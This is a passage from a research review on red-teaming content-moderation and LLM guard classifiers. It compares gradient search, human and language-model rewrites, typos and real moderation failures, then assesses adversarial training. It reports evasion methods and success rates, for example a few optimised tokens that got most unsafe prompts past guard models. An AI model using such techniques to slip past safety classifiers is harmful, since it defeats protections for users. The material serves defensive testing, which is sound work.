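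This comparison makes all the methods look more accurate than they would in a real audit. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the unadjusted estimates on the same benchmark. Both gradient-based methods often gave zero for the rarest tokens because they had found no input that produced the target.

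Applying the approach to moderation would require taking p(x) from a language model, as Wu and Hilton suggest for future work, because the tokens in real comments are not independent. People would also have to judge the texts that the classifier passed.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

Parulekar and Liu propose a different way to estimate small probabilities, which is to split a rare event into a sequence of likelier steps. A one-in-a-million event, for example, can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Their method starts with a population of activation vectors from the model's last layer and scores each by how close it comes to producing the target token. It discards the lowest-scoring vectors and replaces them with copies of the survivors. It then moves the copies by Langevin sampling with a Metropolis–Hastings correction, rejecting any move that takes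 the score below the current threshold, before raising the threshold and repeating the process. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that survive each step.

This avoids most zero estimates, but the Langevin steps follow a distribution fitted to the activations, which does not exactly match the real one. Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates to this mismatch. One of Wu and Hilton's activation methods tends to overestimate instead, and it scored better when the evaluation penalised underestimates heavily. A bigger drawback for testing a moderation classifier is that the method produces a probability but no text for the judges to read. It also requires full access.

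In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original language model, but periodically shift the sampling budget towards unfinished texts that seem more likely to lead to the rare event, using the model's internal representations as a guide. A tester with access to the closed classifier's scores could do something similar by scoring unfinished texts and using those scores as the guide. If the tester continues one promising beginning in ten independent copies, each copy counts as a tenth of a text, so the weights are known exactly. The method needs no gradient.

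## How do gradient-based tests compare with tests written by people and language models?

A tester without gradients can ask people or a language model to write test texts, reuse published ones, or collect texts that a classifier has already failed to flag. These sources need different access and find different failures. Gradient search is good at finding odd strings that no person would think to try, but it is probably poor at finding readable new ways to say something harmful.

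### Editing a known text

People can fool a classifier in very few attempts. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues asked 43 online workers to change single words in film reviews until a sentiment classifier mislabelled them, without changing the reviews' sentiment. The researchers also ran four automatic word-substitution methods, none of which uses gradients, on the same 170 reviews. Other people then judged the sentiment of the altered reviews.

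| Source of edits | Changed the classifier's label | Of these, kept the sentiment | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| Genetic search | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

People produced a valid failure for roughly 28% of the reviews, and TextFooler for 92%. With 1,000 queries, people would find about 20 valid failures and TextFooler about two, but this leaves out the queries used to help the people. The workers' screen highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier, and finding those words takes one query per word, which the count of 10.9 queries doesn't include. For a 200-word review, this would add 200 queries, and people would find only about one valid failure per 1,000 queries. Editing four reviews also took workers 111 minutes on average,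 or about 100 minutes per valid failure.

Allowing the workers to change only single words limited their success. When they could write entire reviews themselves, they fooled the classifier 80% of the time.

Language models can also rephrase whole passages, which helps when queries are scarce. Przybyła and colleagues compared this approach with word substitution on misinformation classifiers, with equal limits of 10, 50, 100 or 250 queries per text. With 50 queries, a word-substitution method called BERT-Attack changed a BERT classifier's label on 35% of short propaganda texts, which averaged 24 words. It never succeeded on news articles averaging 709 words, because it used all 50 queries to find out which words mattered. A language model's rephrasings succeeded on 56% of the propaganda texts and 30% of the articles. A method designed for unlimited queries showed an advantage only at 250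 queries.

Two linguists compared successful texts from both approaches. When they had a preference, they judged the language model's version closer to the original meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. They were more evenly split on naturalness.

This comparison did not include a gradient method, but a surrogate's gradient could rank the words without the queries that used up BERT-Attack's budget. When Przybyła and colleagues modified BERT-Attack to choose words in random order, its success rate on news articles rose from 0% to 11%. A surrogate's ranking might do better than a random one if the surrogate relies on similar words to the target classifier.

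### Looking for a new kind of harm

A developer also needs to know about kinds of harm that the training data does not cover. *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (Lal, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024), based on work done at Google, defines this as a task. Given some toxic comments, a method must generate new toxic comments that the classifier fails to flag and that belong to a type of harm absent from the originals.

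The seeds came from CivilComments, a collection of forum comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity and for five types of toxicity. Lal and colleagues used 97,320 of these comments, of which 7,671 were toxic. They held out one type at a time, took 25 comments without that type as seeds, and had each method rewrite them. They tested the Perspective classifier and used PaLM 2, a Google language model, to classify whether each new text belonged to the held-out type.

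The table compares three methods. The first replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a digital thesaurus. Polyjuice uses GPT-2 to rewrite a sentence in fixed ways, such as negating it or reordering its phrases. Discover-Adapt has PaLM 2 name a kind of toxicity and then rewrite the comment to include it. The last three columns count only texts of the held-out type that the classifier passed.

| Held-out type | Passed: synonyms | Passed: Polyjuice | Passed: Discover-Adapt | New type too: synonyms | New type too: Polyjuice | New type too: Discover-Adapt |
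|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 6.0% | 43.6% | 21.6% | 0% | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| Sexually explicit | 20.0% | 46.2% | 31.5% | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Insult | 16.0% | 35.1% | 26.2% | 0% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Obscene | 18.0% | 47.8% | 32.4% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Threat | 12.0% | 48.6% | 21.6% | 0% | 5.4% | 2.6% |

Synonyms got past the classifier least often, though slightly more often than the paper's text claims (below 10%). The language models did much better, but mostly with variations on the harm already in the seeds. No method met both conditions much more than 5% of the time. In a further test with identity attacks held out, PaLM 2 explained why each comment was toxic and then used the explanation to disguise it. The classifier passed 57.2% of these texts, but none was an identity attack.

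The middle columns probably overstate the language models' success, because they include every text that Perspective passed, even if it was no longer toxic. For example, negating "He is a crook" gives a sentence that Perspective should pass.

The 5% is uncertain too. It amounts to two or three texts in each sample of 50, and PaLM 2 agreed with human labels on identity attacks only 84% of the time. If it wrongly labeled 16% of other texts as identity attacks, those errors alone would account for about 3.5 of Discover-Adapt's 5 percentage points.

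Lal and colleagues left out gradient-based methods because they assumed no access to the weights of the model writing the texts. Such methods seem badly suited to this task anyway, because a search that starts from insults and uses a closeness term will mostly return insults. The tester could add a term that rewards threats, but would first have to think of testing for threats.

### Simple changes and optimised inputs

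Bassani and Sanchez, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested gradient search alongside much simpler changes. They tested 15 systems, made up of 13 guard models and Mistral 7B, a general-purpose language model counted twice because they ran it with two different prompts. They used 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones.

The simple tests either added one typo to each keyword, in five ways, or reworded the prompts in indirect language. The reworded prompts were written by hand because automatic rewriting often changed the meaning. The optimised test used GCG, a search that combines gradients with trial and error to choose a few tokens to add to the end of a prompt. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that the systems missed.

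| Version of the unsafe prompts | Average over 15 systems | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.1% | 0% to 28% |
| Typos, most successful of five versions | 31.3% | 0% to 56% |
| Indirect wording, written by hand | 30.5% | 3% to 51% |
| One optimised token | 44.5% | 8% to 97% |
| Two optimised tokens | 77.7% | 40% to 100% |
| Four optimised tokens | 96.0% | 81% to 100% |

The average hides large differences between tests of the same model. IBM's four Granite Guardian models missed at most 5% of the prompts with typos and 9% of those in indirect language, but four optimised tokens got at least 93% of the prompts past each model. A developer who ran only the first two tests might have thought the models robust. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) describes a similar pattern for chatbots, where people often miss unnatural inputs that full-access methods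 find, although the best language-model testers match experienced people.

The typos revealed more about over-flagging than the gradient search did. Adding them raised the share of safe prompts that the Granite Guardian models flagged from 1–3% to 7–62%, depending on the model and the kind of typo. The models seem to have treated misspelling itself as a sign of harm. Bassani and Sanchez report no optimised versions of the safe prompts, so their gradient search measured only how often the models missed harmful prompts.

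The methods in the table require different amounts of effort. Anyone can add a typo, while GCG needs the guard model's weights and tries many candidates before it returns one. Part of GCG's lead over typos may therefore come from trying more candidates rather than from using the gradient. Comparing GCG with a search that tries the same number of random tokens would measure how much the gradient helps.

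The added tokens leave the original request in place, so the harmful label should usually still be correct. These texts look unnatural, though, so they matter most to a developer worried about deliberate evasion. The indirect versions are closer to what people write. With only 100 prompts, the results for individual models are imprecise. Llama Guard 3 8B, for example, missed 32 of the indirect versions, but its true miss rate on such prompts could plausibly be from 23% to 42%. All the prompts were in English, and the study included no commercial moderation services.

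### Published prompts and new ones

Reusing published prompts takes almost no effort, but developers may have trained their classifiers on them. This contamination can make a classifier look better than it is. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for signs of it by testing ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard 8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

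Every model in the published comparison did worse on the new prompts than on the public ones. However, about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a model that rarely flags anything will look better on the public set. Young's totals allow approximate figures to be calculated for the harmful prompts alone. The ranges cover every possible number of correct answers on the ten new harmless prompts.

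| Guard model | All prompts: public | All prompts: new | Harmful only: public | Harmful only: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drop is real for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. It nearly disappears for Llama Guard 3 8B, because the model caught few harmful prompts in either set. It also nearly disappears for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, which Young singles out for having the smallest drop. That model performed consistently but not well, catching about half the harmful prompts in each set.

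Contamination is only one possible reason for Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy, and Young acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts were also less explicit, which would make them harder for a model that had never seen either set. Some of their labels are debatable too. One example of a hard new prompt is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" Many careful judges would label that harmless, as would a good classifier. A better test of contamination would reword the public prompts while keeping them just as explicit. If accuracy still fell sharply, memorised wording would be the likelier cause.

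The new set has only 145 prompts, so the 33.8% could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 42%, but chance does not explain a fall of 57 points. A more serious limit is that the prompts lack variety. They were written for this one study, more than half belong to two categories, and Young notes a possible bias towards styles expected to succeed. Another writer's 145 prompts might give a very different figure.

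Gradient search and language models can both produce new texts after a classifier has been trained, which avoids the risk that the classifier has memorised those exact texts. Starting a gradient search from well-known public prompts would bring back part of that risk.

### Texts that passed a platform's moderation

The most realistic tests start with real moderation failures. For *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected 5,002 texts that users had reported after the texts passed moderation on Chinese online platforms. Two moderation experts labelled each text independently, and a third checked the result. The researchers then sorted the texts into 229 groups by meaning and method of avoiding detection.

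They used the groups to test 13 language models as moderators. Over 12 rounds, another language model rewrote the texts in each group and adjusted its approach based on which rewrites the moderator had allowed. This method needs only the moderator's labels, not its scores or gradients. A rewrite counted as a success if the moderator allowed it and a language-model judge still detected the harm. The final success rate averaged 80.3% against seven leading models and 91.2% against six smaller ones.

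Jian and colleagues call these rates conservative. People checked a sample of rewrites that had passed moderation and found that 83.8% of those the judge had accepted were harmful. Multiplying 80.3% by that precision would give about 67%, but that figure leaves out harmful rewrites that the judge wrongly rejected. Jian and colleagues report that the judge made this error more often than it accepted harmless rewrites. The benchmark has no harmless texts, so it does not measure over-flagging.

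Jian and colleagues did not test whether gradient search would have found the original 5,002 texts, but there are reasons to doubt that it would. Many of the texts work because readers share knowledge that the classifier lacks. If the embeddings do not connect a disguised expression with its meaning, a closeness term based on them will score the disguised text as unrelated to the original. If they do connect the two, the classifier is more likely to catch the disguised text.

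The fluency term causes a similar problem, since a language model may give unusual writing a very low probability. Suppose a real but unusual text has a fluency energy 20 higher than an ordinary sample and a classifier energy 4 lower. Its total energy is 16 higher, so a faithful sampler would return the ordinary sample about nine million times for each time it returned the unusual text. Giving the classifier term more weight would help, but the sampler would then also return the mass of nonsense described earlier.

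Anyone with an open classifier and access to such texts could check this without running a search, by calculating the energy of each real text and comparing it with the energies of the sampler's output. If the real texts had much higher energies, the sampler would almost never produce them. The real texts could still serve as seeds, and the gradient could guide a search for nearby variations that people had not yet tried.

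### Access, cost and yield

A literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares gradient search with people or language models on the same content-moderation classifier at an equal query budget. Przybyła and colleagues set equal budgets but tested no gradient method. Bassani and Sanchez tested one, but gave it more access and more attempts than they gave the simple changes. The table therefore combines results from different classifiers and is only a rough guide.

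| Source of test texts | Access to the classifier | Main cost | Most useful for finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | None to write, a label or score to revise | Writers' time | Indirect wording that keeps its meaning | Few texts per hour |
| Language models | None to write, a label or score to revise | Reading the results | Fluent rephrasings, even of long texts | Seldom leave the seed's type of harm |
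| Word-substitution search | Label or score | Queries | Single words that change the label | Long texts when queries are limited |
| Gradient search | Full, or an open surrogate | Computing and reading | Odd strings that defeat otherwise robust models | Unnatural text |
| Published prompts | Label | Very little | Known weaknesses | Possible contamination |
| Texts that passed moderation | None, but needs the platform's records | Collection and expert labelling | Failures that occur in practice | Harm that nobody reported |

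It would be fairer to give each method the same total budget for computing, queries and human work than to give each the same query budget, because gradient search does most of its computing on the tester's own computer. The methods could then be compared by how many distinct valid failures each finds.

Human reading could take up much of that budget. Jian and colleagues' experts each labelled about 100 texts a day, at roughly 2.45 yuan per text. At Discover-Adapt's rates for identity attacks, the classifier would pass 216 of 1,000 generated texts, and PaLM 2 would place about 50 of those in the new category. Checking all 216 would take one expert about two days. A faster generator would not shorten that time, but one that produced fewer harmless or unreadable texts would let the expert find more real failures in the same two days.

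## Does training on the failures found make a classifier more robust?

Once people have confirmed which test inputs are valid failures, the developer can add them to the training data with their correct labels and retrain the classifier. This method, called adversarial training, usually helps the classifier with the kinds of failure it trained on. The benefit for other kinds is much less certain, and the retrained classifier can wrongly flag more acceptable text.

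### Robustness or familiarity

The developer first runs a search against the current classifier to generate test inputs. People then label them, because training on a harmless text with a "harmful" label would teach the classifier to over-flag. In the third step, the developer retrains the classifier to lower a combined loss:

loss = average of L(x, y) over ordinary texts + λ · average of L(x', y) over test inputs

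Here L is the negative log of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label y, and λ sets the weight of the test inputs. In the last step, the developer tests the new classifier on failures found by a method that wasn't used in training.

Without this last step, a classifier can appear robust when it has only learned to recognise text produced by the search. Suppose a search disguises insults with archaic words such as "thy". One retrained classifier learns what these words mean in a sentence, while another learns only to treat "thy" as a sign of harm. The table gives invented figures for the share of texts that each classifier flags.

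| Texts | Before retraining | Learned the meaning | Learned the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| New insults from the same search | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Insults disguised by another method | 20% | 60% | 21% |
| Harmless texts with archaic words | 5% | 6% | 70% |

A developer who tests only on new texts from the same search can't tell the two classifiers apart. The large drops that Young found between public and new prompts may come from the same kind of familiarity.

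The comparison also needs a fixed false positive rate, because training on many harmful texts can raise the scores of all texts. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold and doesn't make the classifier better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones.

### Twice as long to find a failure

Redwood Research's injury classifier is an early case with unusually direct measurements. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a language model added one sentence to fan-fiction stories, and a 304-million-parameter classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured.

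The training had three rounds. Contractors first wrote injurious continuations that scored below 0.05. GPT-3 then paraphrased these failures. In the last round, contractors rewrote texts with a tool that highlighted the tokens with the largest gradients and listed replacements by how much each would lower the score. The rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 labelled texts. Each addition replaced an equal number of ordinary texts, so any improvement in the later classifiers did not come from having more data.

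The table shows the average time contractors needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

The time needed to find a failure roughly doubled, but one person with the tool could still find one in under half an hour. Contractors had also used both methods during training, so neither row measures robustness to an unseen method. The intermediate classifiers are better evidence, because finding failures with the tool already took longer after the first two rounds, before the training data contained any texts made with it.

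Adversarial training made no visible difference on ordinary continuations. Every version missed 2 or 3 of 2,447 injurious texts, so few that even a halving of the miss rate would not be detectable. The false positive rate stayed between 24.5% and 27.8%, high from the start because Ziegler and colleagues had set the threshold at about 0.2%. A story generator can tolerate that rate because it can write another sentence when the classifier rejects one, but a comment platform could hardly reject a quarter of its harmless comments.

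Redwood Research later judged its results less favourably. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the team suspects that much of the gain came from the classifier recognising "telltale signs" of the texts its contractors produced. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted texts held out for validation, although people had labelled about two-thirds of them injurious. A team member also spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a description of an unmistakable, fatal injury that scored 0.10%.

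The team updated the classifier only once while collecting texts with the tool, and many contractors kept using the same simple tactics. Redwood Research suggests retraining after each of many small batches instead, so that a tactic soon stops working and contractors have to find others. It also regrets that most of the training texts were borderline cases, so the classifier was trained on few examples of the worst failures.

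The former team member who described the nonsense strings also recalled that the team had tried several automated searches, including one that generated complete texts, without significantly improving adversarial training. The cause could have been small models or the nonsense strings, but the experience is still a reason not to assume that a search that finds many failures will supply good training data.

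### Testing on an unseen method

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2023) included an attack method that was not used in training. The Amazon team trained a BERT model to classify tweets as harmless, offensive or hateful. Their search ranks the words of a toxic tweet by importance, then swaps them for synonyms or misspellings until the classifier calls the tweet harmless. One version measures a word's importance by deleting it, and the other by replacing it with a placeholder.

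| Failures used in training | Success of search, deletion | Success of search, placeholder | Average recall on ordinary tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 72.2% | 0.71 |
| From the same search | 22.0% | 11.2% | 0.72 |
| From five other methods | 8.3% | 6.1% | 0.64 |

Training the classifier on examples from five other methods protected it against the search better than training it on the search's own examples. Variety seems to have mattered more than an exact match, which is encouraging for a developer who can't predict the next method. But Bespalov and colleagues suggest that the search may share underlying patterns with those five methods. A method that rewrote whole sentences would be a harder test.

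The gain came with a 7-point fall in average recall on ordinary tweets. This average covers all three labels, including "harmless", so the classifier may have missed more harmful tweets, flagged more harmless ones, or confused the two toxic labels more often.

The success rates are also not enough to show whether the classifier became more robust. The searches started only from toxic tweets, so every altered tweet in the training data was labelled toxic. The classifier could have learned to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of toxicity, as IBM's guard models seemed to do in Bassani and Sanchez's typo test. Running the same search on harmless tweets would show whether this had happened.

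### A repair that works like a higher threshold

Furniturewala and Zubiaga tried to make classifiers more robust by switching off parts of them. BERT and RoBERTa each contain 144 attention heads, which pass information between the tokens of a text. The researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero, then checked whether the classifier did better on texts that their gradient search had altered. In RoBERTa trained on Wikipedia comments, switching off a single head raised accuracy on these texts by 70.4 percentage points.

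They then compared switching off two heads with two kinds of training. Augmentation adds one altered text for every three ordinary ones. The other method, which uses the fast gradient method (FGM), generates no text at all. It adds a vector r to the embeddings during training:

r = ε g / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the loss and ε is the length of the step, which was 1. The result matches no text, so nobody can label it and it keeps the original's label. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on ordinary texts, then on altered ones.

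| Method | BERT, Wikipedia | RoBERTa, Wikipedia | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9%, 0% | 94.5%, 0% | 82.3%, 0.2% | 86.2%, 0% |
| Two heads off | 94.7%, 66.0% | 93.9%, 73.1% | 81.4%, 29.1% | 85.5%, 29.8% |
| FGM | 95.0%, 42.7% | 94.9%, 69.0% | 83.2%, 35.0% | 86.9%, 38.7% |
| Augmentation | 88.7%, 65.8% | 83.6%, 59.1% | 82.9%, 45.3% | 86.5%, 58.9% |

Switching off two heads appears to do little harm on Wikipedia comments, but only 7.9% of those comments were toxic. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga varied that share, RoBERTa's loss of ordinary accuracy rose from 1.7 points at 10% toxic to 36.9 points at 90%. Extending this trend to all-toxic and all-harmless sets implies that the repaired classifier catches about 41 fewer of every 100 toxic comments and wrongly flags about 3 fewer of every 100 harmless ones.

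The gain on altered texts can be split in the same way. It fell from 87.1 points when 10% of the texts were toxic to 9.9 when 90% were, which implies that the repair corrected about 97% of the harmless texts and almost none of the toxic ones. The researchers describe the suppressed head as a detector of toxic text. Switching it off reduces over-flagging by making the classifier more lenient, much as a higher threshold would, but doesn't help it catch the toxic texts it misses. The figures for BERT on Wikipedia comments follow the same pattern.

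On Wikipedia comments, augmentation had the opposite problem: RoBERTa flagged more harmless comments. Its accuracy on ordinary comments fell to 83.6%, which means that even if it misclassified every toxic comment, it also flagged at least 9% of the harmless ones, compared with at most 6% before. On ToxiGen, augmentation gave the best results without lowering accuracy on ordinary text. The ToxiGen result is the most direct evidence here that failures from a gradient search can help repair a classifier, but the test texts came from the same kind of search as the training texts.

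FGM was unstable on Wikipedia comments. RoBERTa's accuracy on altered texts fell from 69.0% after one pass through the training data to 12.4% after two. Its accuracy on unaltered texts stayed above 93%, so a developer who tracked only that figure would have missed the drop.

The effect of switching off two heads also differed between demographic groups. For BERT on Wikipedia comments, accuracy on altered texts rose by 49.7 points for comments mentioning Black people, 57.5 for White people, 90.0 for Hindus and 100 for people with intellectual or learning disabilities. The last two figures come from fewer than 30 texts each. On ToxiGen, the gains ranged from 9.8 points for statements about Chinese people to 43.2 for those about Native Americans.

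Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret these gaps as unequal vulnerability built into the heads. The gaps on Wikipedia comments may have a simpler explanation. Since the repair corrects almost only harmless texts, a group with more toxic comments among its altered texts will show a smaller gain. Reporting missed harm and over-flagging separately for each group would distinguish the two explanations.

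### Hardening guard models

Guard models can improve a great deal with little new data. *Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) added small trainable networks to Llama Guard 3 8B, left the model's own weights unchanged, and trained the additions on 600 texts, half of them altered. Average accuracy across twelve methods of altering text rose from 2.8% to 94.2% on one benchmark, from 2.0% to 92.3% on a second and from 22.2% to 86.8% on a third. Accuracy was lowest on rewritten sentences, with a low of 66% on the third benchmark.

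Accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 100% to 92%. The 100% is an artefact of the labelling. Lv and colleagues accepted a label only when Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and human checkers agreed, so the original model could not be wrong on these texts and the hardened one could not improve on it. The results don't show how much of the 8-point loss came from missed harm and how much from over-flagging. The training texts also covered the same broad kinds of alteration as the tests, so familiarity with those alterations may explain any gain in robustness.

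Developers can also train a classifier for consistency, without new human labels. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a language model to paraphrase texts, then trained six guard models to give all versions of a text similar scores. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the flip rate, which is the share of texts for which at least one paraphrase changes the label, fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, averaged over three levels of confidence. The model's accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

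Training a model to rate paraphrases consistently can make it less accurate. When Pinneri and Louizos trained models towards the average score of each set of paraphrases, the models' labels changed less often between paraphrases, partly because the models rated everything as safer, and accuracy fell. Their preferred method uses a more cautious target, which can lead a model to rate safe text as unsafe. Before training, Llama Guard 3 8B rated "Don't let anyone in" unsafe and "Prevent any unauthorized access" safe. Afterwards, it rated both unsafe.

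Unfamiliar styles, such as legalese and pirate talk, gave mixed results. Flips became rarer in all six models for texts the models had confidently rated unsafe, but more common in three models for texts they had confidently rated safe. In the larger Granite Guardian model, the flip rate for these safe-rated texts rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. If the original ratings were right and the paraphrases preserved the meaning, these flips are safe texts wrongly flagged as unsafe.

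Newer work measures or tries to prevent this side effect. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026), a hardened guard model flagged 5.0% of a set of harmless texts, while a separate detector flagged 54.8%. *DARWIN* (2026) alters harmless prompts as well as harmful ones for training, which should stop a model from treating alteration itself as a sign of harm.

### What an outside auditor can contribute

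An auditor who cannot retrain the classifier can still give the developer examples labelled by judges. Each should come with the policy the judges applied and the classifier's version and threshold. The auditor should add harmless texts with the same unusual features, so that the developer doesn't train only on harmful ones. Before sending failures found on a surrogate, the auditor should check them against the real classifier. Of the altered texts that fooled Furniturewala and Zubiaga's small classifiers, only 2% to 15% also fooled Llama Guard 2.

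A description of the failing region can be more useful than the examples. If the auditor can show that a particular word causes the failures, like the slang word in the earlier example, the developer can collect many more texts containing it or look for the cause in the training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traced one group of missed harms to an imbalance in two widely used training sets, where one kind of phrase appeared almost only with harmless labels. Correcting for this removed about 79% of the resulting failures on two benchmarks and preserved performance on standard tests.

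After the repair, the auditor should retest on fresh samples, because the developer could have fixed only the supplied texts. The auditor can rerun the original search from new seeds and add a method that the developer has not seen. The search has to run against the repaired classifier, since retesting old failures shows only whether old weaknesses remain. The auditor can then measure progress as Redwood did, by comparing the number of queries or minutes needed to find each valid failure before and after the repair.

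The retest also needs harmless texts, and enough of both harmful and harmless ones. If the classifier missed 16% of harmful texts before the repair and misses 16 of 200 afterwards, the measured rate is now 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 13%. If the false positive rate on harmless texts in the same style has risen from 5% to 20%, the auditor should ask for the original classifier's results at a threshold that also gives 20%, because lowering the threshold alone might have reduced missed harm by the same amount.
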